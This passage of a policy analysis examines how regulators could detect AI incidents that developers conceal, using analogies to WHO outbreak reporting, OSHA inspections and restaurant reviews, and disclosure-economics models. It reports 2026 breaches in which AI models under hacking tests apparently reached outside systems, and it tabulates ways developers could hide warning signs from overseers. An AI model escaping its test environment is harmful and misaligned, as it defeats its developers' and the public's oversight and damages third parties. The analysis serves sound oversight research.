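The World Health Organization (WHO) faces a similar problem, because governments sometimes hide outbreaks to protect trade and tourism. Since 2007, its International Health Regulations have let it act on information from sources other than governments, such as news reports. It must first ask the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

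Unofficial sources have often been the first to reveal disease outbreaks. *The Global Public Health Intelligence Network and Early Warning Outbreak Detection* (Mykhalovskiy and Weir, 2006) reports that the WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and that a Canadian system for scanning the news had been first to pick up 56% of them. This figure can't be used to estimate false alarms, because it doesn't measure what share of news reports turned out to be right. It also depends on where journalists work, since the system is less likely to pick up an outbreak in a region with few reporters or heavy censorship.

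The WHO still depends on the country's reply. On 1 January 2020, it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received information on 3 January, after two days instead of one, and the early answers left out a great deal.

The WHO's procedure would suit AI incidents well because it starts with a private question and a short deadline, and gives the WHO a next step if the answer is poor. The evidence from the WHO applies less well to indirect signals, because a rumour that people are falling ill in a particular town is a claim about the event itself, much like a leak or a direct trace. An indirect signal would be more like the local health minister resigning, and the WHO's record doesn't show whether that would be worth asking about.

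#### Workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a small fraction of American workplaces each year. For one of its programmes, it listed workplaces with high injury rates and randomly chose some to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA had not picked. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

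They then estimated that OSHA would have averted more than twice as many injuries if it had inspected the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. So a regulator may not need to know where an inspection would do the most good if it can predict where the problems are.

OSHA had the advantage of years of injury records from thousands of workplaces, though, whereas a regulator of frontier AI has about a dozen companies and very few confirmed incidents. But OSHA's records came from the employers, so a workplace that hid its injuries would have looked safe. A regulator that targeted AI developers by the number of incidents they had disclosed would have the same problem and send its inspectors to the most candid companies.

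The lottery may be the more useful idea. A regulator that checked one or two developers a year at random, regardless of signals, would slowly learn how often incidents occur where nothing looks wrong, a base rate that outsiders can't measure.

#### Online restaurant reviews

Restaurant reviews are a closer match for indirect signals, because most reviewers never see the kitchen. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues trained software on Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants to distinguish severe hygiene offenders from restaurants with no violations, and it was 82% accurate.

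Even taken at face value, that result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the software missed severe offenders at the same rate as it wrongly flagged other restaurants, it would be about 4.6 times as likely to flag a severe offender as any other restaurant. Where one restaurant in 20 is a severe offender, a flagged restaurant would then have only a 19% chance of being one.

*Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) also identifies a serious flaw in the test. The original study used only 612 of roughly 13,000 inspections, those with extremely good or bad scores, but inspectors also have to deal with the restaurants in between. On the full set, reviews predicted scores less well than a restaurant's inspection history did, and adding reviews to what the city already knew did not significantly improve predictions.

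*When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, a second paper by the same two researchers, showed that using consumer reviews to choose which restaurants to inspect could disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. Reviewers' prejudices can lead to extra inspections even if no inspector is prejudiced.

Reviews worked better when officials looked for specific complaints. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases of Foodborne Illness* (Harrison, Jorder et al., 2014) describes a trial in New York City in which software searched about 294,000 Yelp reviews and flagged 893 that might describe food poisoning. Epidemiologists read these, followed up the most promising and interviewed 27 reviewers. They found three outbreaks that nobody had reported to the city, and inspectors then found violations at all three restaurants. Only about 3% of the likely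 illnesses in the reviews had reached the city's complaints line.

In Seattle, the general tone of restaurant reviews added little to official records, while in New York, customers' descriptions of getting ill after a particular meal led investigators to real outbreaks. This contrast weakens the case for indirect signals. It suggests that a regulator of AI developers should spend most of its effort on leaks and direct traces, such as strange posts on a forgotten wiki, and use delays and departures mainly to decide where to look for them.

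### Objections to asking

#### Fishing expeditions

A regulator with broad powers to demand information may use them too broadly. The Alabama subpoena demanded all documents relating to the Hugging Face breach and to the testing that led to it, which could easily mean millions of pages. It also required OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Such a list would help investigators find witnesses, but the company would have to compile it, and staff might then hesitate to raise concerns.

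Broad questions may not be worth the time they take, even though American courts allow them. A narrow question about a short period takes less work to answer, so a lower probability of a hidden incident is enough to justify asking it. Regulators could let developers identify employees by role instead of name at first. They could also set a date on which an inquiry closes unless the answers have raised that probability.

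A harder objection is that inquiries based on weak signals will mostly trouble innocent companies. If the probability of a hidden incident is 7%, 93 out of 100 requests would go to developers with nothing to hide. Under the decision rule, this is acceptable as long as the requests impose little burden. It would not be acceptable if each request became public, since a company about to list its shares could lose far more from a headline than from the work of answering. Requests that rest only on signals should therefore stay confidential, as the WHO's first questions do.

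#### Unequal treatment

OpenAI received most of the official attention in 2026. It had the most serious known incidents, but journalists also watch it more closely than any other developer. A regulator that follows the news would copy that imbalance, much as restaurant inspectors who rely on reviews could copy the reviewers' prejudices. Politics could also skew which developers are investigated. The first 15 attorneys general to demand records were all Republicans, and a developer allied with the other party might reasonably wonder whether signals were the real reason for a request.

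The standard question removes much of this problem because every developer gets it on the same day. For later steps, a regulator could publish its list of signals and thresholds in advance, and compare each company with its own past behavior. Random checks would also help, because companies chosen by lottery could not complain of being singled out. Even with these measures, a regulator would see fewer signals from a private developer in a country with little press freedom.

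#### Trade secrets and candour

Logs of an incident can reveal how a developer trains its models, and a description of an unfixed flaw would be useful to attackers. Regulators have had sensitive material stolen before. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on company results that were not yet public. The confidentiality duties that already cover incident reports make officials less likely to leak material, but they do not protect against a break-in.

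A regulator can limit how much confidential information it holds by reading the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises, taking away only notes, and asking for a description of the incident before any technical detail. A developer can't fairly cite trade secrets to withhold the date of an incident or the number of outsiders affected.

Legal liability may be a stronger reason for developers to hold back. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is information a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want. GovAI recommends pilot schemes that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly. The federal task force may be taking a similar approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's site, reports that the task force advised agencies in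 mid-November to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily.

But a federal promise would not automatically bind California, which sued OpenAI in the same month. A developer deciding how much to tell one regulator has to expect that others may eventually read the answer.

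## How developers would respond to being watched

If regulators and journalists started to treat delays, policy edits and resignations as signs of an incident, some developers might disclose incidents earlier, because silence would look worse than it does now. Others might keep the incidents secret and get rid of the signs. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when companies volunteer bad news, and their models give some idea of which response to expect.

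### Why silence can work

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company gains nothing by hiding bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* gives the example of a salesman whose customers assume that anything he leaves out is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose a company's news is equally likely to have any value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the company can either prove that value or stay silent. Outsiders judge a silent company by the average of all silent companies. If only companies above 0.5 disclose, the silent ones average 0.25, so a company at 0.4 looks better if it discloses too. Once every company above 0.25 has disclosed, the average falls to 0.125. This continues until all but the very worst have disclosed.

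The argument fails if outsiders aren't sure that the company has any news, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). A silent company may be hiding something, or it may not know anything. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* why this helps companies with bad news. Companies that know nothing are average on the whole, so a company with bad news looks better than it should if it also stays silent.

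Let *p* be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that the company knows its own value, and suppose it conceals everything below a threshold *t*. Silence then comes from companies that know nothing (a share of 1 − p, with an average value of ½) and from companies that are hiding something (a share of p × t, with an average value of t/2). A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so its value must equal the average value of silent companies:

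t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

Solving for *t* gives:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

| Probability that the company knows (p) | Share of outcomes it hides (t) | Out of 100 companies: know nothing / hide / reveal | Chance that a silent company is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Worst 41% | 50 / 21 / 29 | 29% |
| 0.75 | Worst 33% | 25 / 25 / 50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | Worst 24% | 10 / 22 / 68 | 68% |
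| 0.99 | Worst 9% | 1 / 9 / 90 | 90% |

The number of companies that hide something is almost the same at 0.5 and 0.9, because at 0.9 each informed company hides less but more companies have something to hide. Better monitoring at AI developers could therefore greatly increase the number of incidents they disclose without reducing the number they conceal.

Indirect signals could encourage disclosure by raising *p*, the probability outsiders assign to the developer knowing something. Developers react only to incidents they have noticed, so a postponed model or a rewritten policy is evidence of that knowledge. If a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises *p* from 50% to 71%, the developer hides the worst 35% instead of the worst 41%. This modest improvement happens only if the developer expects outsiders to notice the signal. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found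 the same direction of effect in a model where investors sometimes learn whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the company withholds.

A rumour about the news itself can have the opposite effect. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a public report that may be accurate or worthless, and outsiders can't tell which. If the company says nothing, outsiders may doubt the report, because a company that knew something might have confirmed it. The company then withholds more bad news than it would without the report, although outsiders may still know more overall because they have the report.

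This result could apply to leaks, but it assumes that the company decides before it knows what the report contains. In a version where the company sees the report first, a worse report makes it disclose more, up to a point. This version is closer to what happens when a reporter phones for comment, which is how Google came to disclose its Gemini breaches.

### Where AI developers differ from the model

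In the model, a company with good news can prove it, but a developer that has had no incident can't easily prove that, so it stays silent, just like one that is hiding a breach. The closest it can come to proof is publishing the results of a search. Anthropic did something like this when it published the result of its wider search in September, but outsiders can't repeat that search, and an earlier one had missed a breach.

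Developers also decide how hard to look for incidents, but in the model, whether a company knows its own value is a matter of luck. Smith notes that outsiders' average valuation is the same however much companies hide, because outsiders allow for the hiding. So in the model, a company neither gains nor loses on average by finding out its own value. But if regulators fine concealment, not looking becomes the safer choice, because a company can't conceal an incident it doesn't know about.

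Disclosure can also cost a company money, because it may reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits. If disclosure costs *c*, and outsiders are certain that the company knows its value, the company hides any value below 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, it hides the worst 20% of values.

Legal duties encourage disclosure, though sometimes only weakly. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies with a duty to disclose still compare the penalties for silence with the cost of complying. SB 53's fines would matter little in that comparison for a frontier developer. But managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for openness, or fear that investors will sue them for disclosing too late.

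The models also assume that outsiders are properly suspicious of silence, but many people aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players with unfavourable information tended to withhold it, and many of the players facing them weren't suspicious enough of this unless they received repeated feedback. The public gets very little feedback about AI incidents, since it may learn months later, or never, that a developer's silence hid one.

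Regular reporting dates might encourage developers to disclose. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) examines streetcar companies in the 1890s, when a new quarterly newspaper supplement gave them a place to publish their earnings. A quarter of the companies withheld their figures from the first issue, but almost all of these began publishing within the next couple of issues, the better performers first. A regulator could give AI developers a similar occasion by publishing a quarterly list of those that had answered its standard question, while keeping the answers confidential.

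### Why disclosures came in clusters

Bad news from companies often comes out in bunches. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya summarises a model he built with Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer in which managers expect public news about their industry. A manager may hold back even fairly good news, because good industry news could raise the share price further than disclosure would. If the industry news is bad enough, the manager no longer gains by waiting and discloses at once. Good industry news doesn't trigger a similar cluster of disclosures.

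The simple model above illustrates this roughly. At p = 0.5, a company at 0.3 stays silent because outsiders value a silent company at 0.41. If bad industry news then convinces outsiders that no company is above 0.5, they value a silent company at about 0.21. The company at 0.3 now does better by speaking, but a company at 0.1 still stays silent.

Something similar seems to have happened in banking. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. They presumably already knew about their own bad loans.

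AI developers seem to have disclosed one incident after another in 2026 partly because one company's disclosure led others to search for incidents. Although OpenAI's admission on 21 July was bad news for the whole industry, Anthropic had nothing to time strategically, if its own account is right. Anthropic says the admission prompted the search that found its first three breaches. OpenAI also told ITPro that the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to review its agents' activity more broadly.

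Strategy may have played a larger part at the other companies that used Irregular, the testing vendor. They learned of their breaches by late July at the latest, when Irregular warned them, and then had to decide when to publish. The breaches at OpenAI and Meta were both public by 7 August (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Anthropic had named Irregular by then, but when Martin asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem, it wouldn't say. Outsiders therefore had little reason to suspect Google, which waited another six weeks to publish. A company in Dye's model would also wait while *p* was low, though Google may also have needed the time to investigate.

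Companies can also choose when to disclose an incident. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that Meta's admission came one day after it launched a new product, Muse Code. Meta may have waited so that the admission wouldn't distract from the launch, or the timing may be a coincidence.

The incidents that a developer already knew about before 21 July are the best test of the strategic explanation, and the evidence from them is mixed. The German wiki, which OpenAI had probably known about since June, was the kind of moderately bad news that a company in Acharya's model would release after a shock, but OpenAI did not disclose it for another six weeks. Anthropic's contractor breach fits the model better, because the company had known about it since April and seems to have published it only after the wave began. But the disclosure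 came in a general risk report, which Anthropic might have published anyway.

Developers' searches of their own records and the vendor's warning therefore explain most of the 2026 cluster better than strategy does. Regulators could check this by asking each developer when it first learned of each incident. Whichever explanation is right, the weeks after a public incident are a good time to ask, because developers are already searching their records and are least inclined to stay silent.

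### How developers could game the signals

| Signal | How a developer could weaken it | What this would cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Announce no date, or only "later this year" | Customers can't plan around the launch |
| Framework change | Publish small revisions every month, so that none stands out | Some staff and legal time |
| Departures | Pay people to stay until a chosen date, or keep them on as advisers | Money, and the leaver has to agree |
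| Security hiring | Use contractors, recruiters, internal transfers and vague job titles | A smaller choice of applicants |
| Leaks | Tell fewer employees about an incident | Fewer people can help to fix it |

Nobody has shown that a developer did any of this in 2026 to mislead outsiders. Most of it is ordinary business practice, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that motive.

*Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) cites Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's result that managers put too much effort into whatever most affects the measures outsiders can see. A developer that is being watched might likewise put effort into looking calm that should go into security.

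Some kinds of gaming damage a signal much more than others. In the earlier example of 100 quarters, developers postponed a model in 5 of the 10 quarters with an undisclosed incident and 18 of the other 90, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Suppose developers announce dates so rarely that outsiders see only half of all postponements. Outsiders get fewer warnings, but each is as informative as before, because the vagueness hides the same share of postponements in quarters with and without an incident. If developers instead hide only the 3 postponements that an incident caused, outsiders see 2 in 10 and 18 in 90. The ratio falls to 1, and the signal becomes worthless. Monthly framework edits have the same effect, because revisions then appear in every quarter, whether or not there was an incident.

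Tighter access to information worries me less as a problem for outsiders than as a danger inside the company.

Secrecy within a company reduces both resignations and leaks, because employees can't resign over an incident or tell a reporter about it if they haven't heard of it. It also hides the incident from engineers who might recognise the same fault elsewhere. Anthropic found its January breach while preparing to share transcripts with METR, and a more secretive company might have missed it.

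Direct traces, such as the records a developer's models leave on other organisations' servers, are harder to manipulate. A developer can avoid leaving them by sealing its test environments properly, which regulators want anyway. It could instead disguise where its traffic comes from, but that would be very hard to explain if anyone found out.

If a regulator publishes its list of signals to be fair to companies, it also tells them what to hide. It could publish the kinds of behaviour it looks at but keep the exact thresholds private. Random checks don't have this problem, because a developer's outward behaviour doesn't affect whether it is selected.

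### Would scrutiny punish caution?

The most serious objection to watching developers is that many of the signals are things they ought to do. A developer should delay a model it doesn't understand and hire security staff before it needs them. In July, Anthropic halted its hacking tests because it suspected that Claude had reached the internet. If every pause led to a public inquiry, a company in that position might let the tests run until it was certain.

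If developers launch on time to avoid a regulator's questions, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of asking. In the 100 quarters, suppose the regulator sends a request after each of the 23 postponements. Each request imposes a burden equal to 1 unit of harm, and uncovering an incident averts 20 units. Even if the requests uncover all 5 incidents, the net gain is 77 units. Now suppose some developers skip delays that would each have averted 20 units. Four skipped delays would add 80 units of harm and remove the burden of only four requests, which would cancel almost the whole gain.

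#### Ask neutral questions

Asking every developer the same question every quarter avoids this problem, because a company can't avoid the question by launching on time. Each question uses 0.2 units, so asking in all 100 quarters uses 20. Developers had noticed the incident in at least 6 of the 10 incident quarters, so truthful answers would avert at least 120 units, for a net gain of at least 100. If only half of those answers were truthful, the minimum gain would fall to 40, still more than the 27 gained by requests made after postponements if those also worked half the time.

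A careful company can more easily explain a particular delay if the regulator asks "What changed in the schedule, and why?" rather than "What are you hiding?", which treats the delay as an offence.

#### Protect prompt reporters

Protecting companies that report quickly lowers the cost of disclosure. In the example where disclosure cost 0.1 and the company hid the worst 20%, halving that cost would reduce the hidden share to 10%.

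Even with this protection, a company whose model broke into somebody else's systems should pay for the damage, however quickly it reported the incident. Regulators also have to decide what "prompt" means. If the reporting period starts when the developer learns of an incident, a company that never searches its records can always count as prompt. Regulators could therefore protect only developers that can document regular searches, and treat a company more leniently when it finds an incident itself than when a victim reports it.

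#### Penalise concealment, not the signal

The penalty should depend on whether a developer hid an incident, not on whether it delayed the model, because a developer that delays a model and reports the incident behind it has done what regulators want. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter hiding. With a 50% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine costs a company $500,000 on average, which is trivial compared with what a scandal could cost it just before a share listing.

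*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models how one party's disclosure affects whether others disclose. It encourages them when hiding information is costly. When disclosing is costly, it discourages them, and better outside information can leave the audience worse off. Whether indirect signals help outsiders may therefore depend on whether the law makes hiding an incident more costly than disclosing it.

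At present, developers that disclose an incident often fare worse than those that conceal it. Regulators can penalise concealment only if the developer had a duty to disclose, and no breakout of 2026 clearly met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. They would also have to prove that the developer knew about the incident, using security alerts or staff messages that it might not have kept. A penalty that applies only to known incidents also gives companies a reason not to look for them, so lawmakers would need to require companies to search as well.
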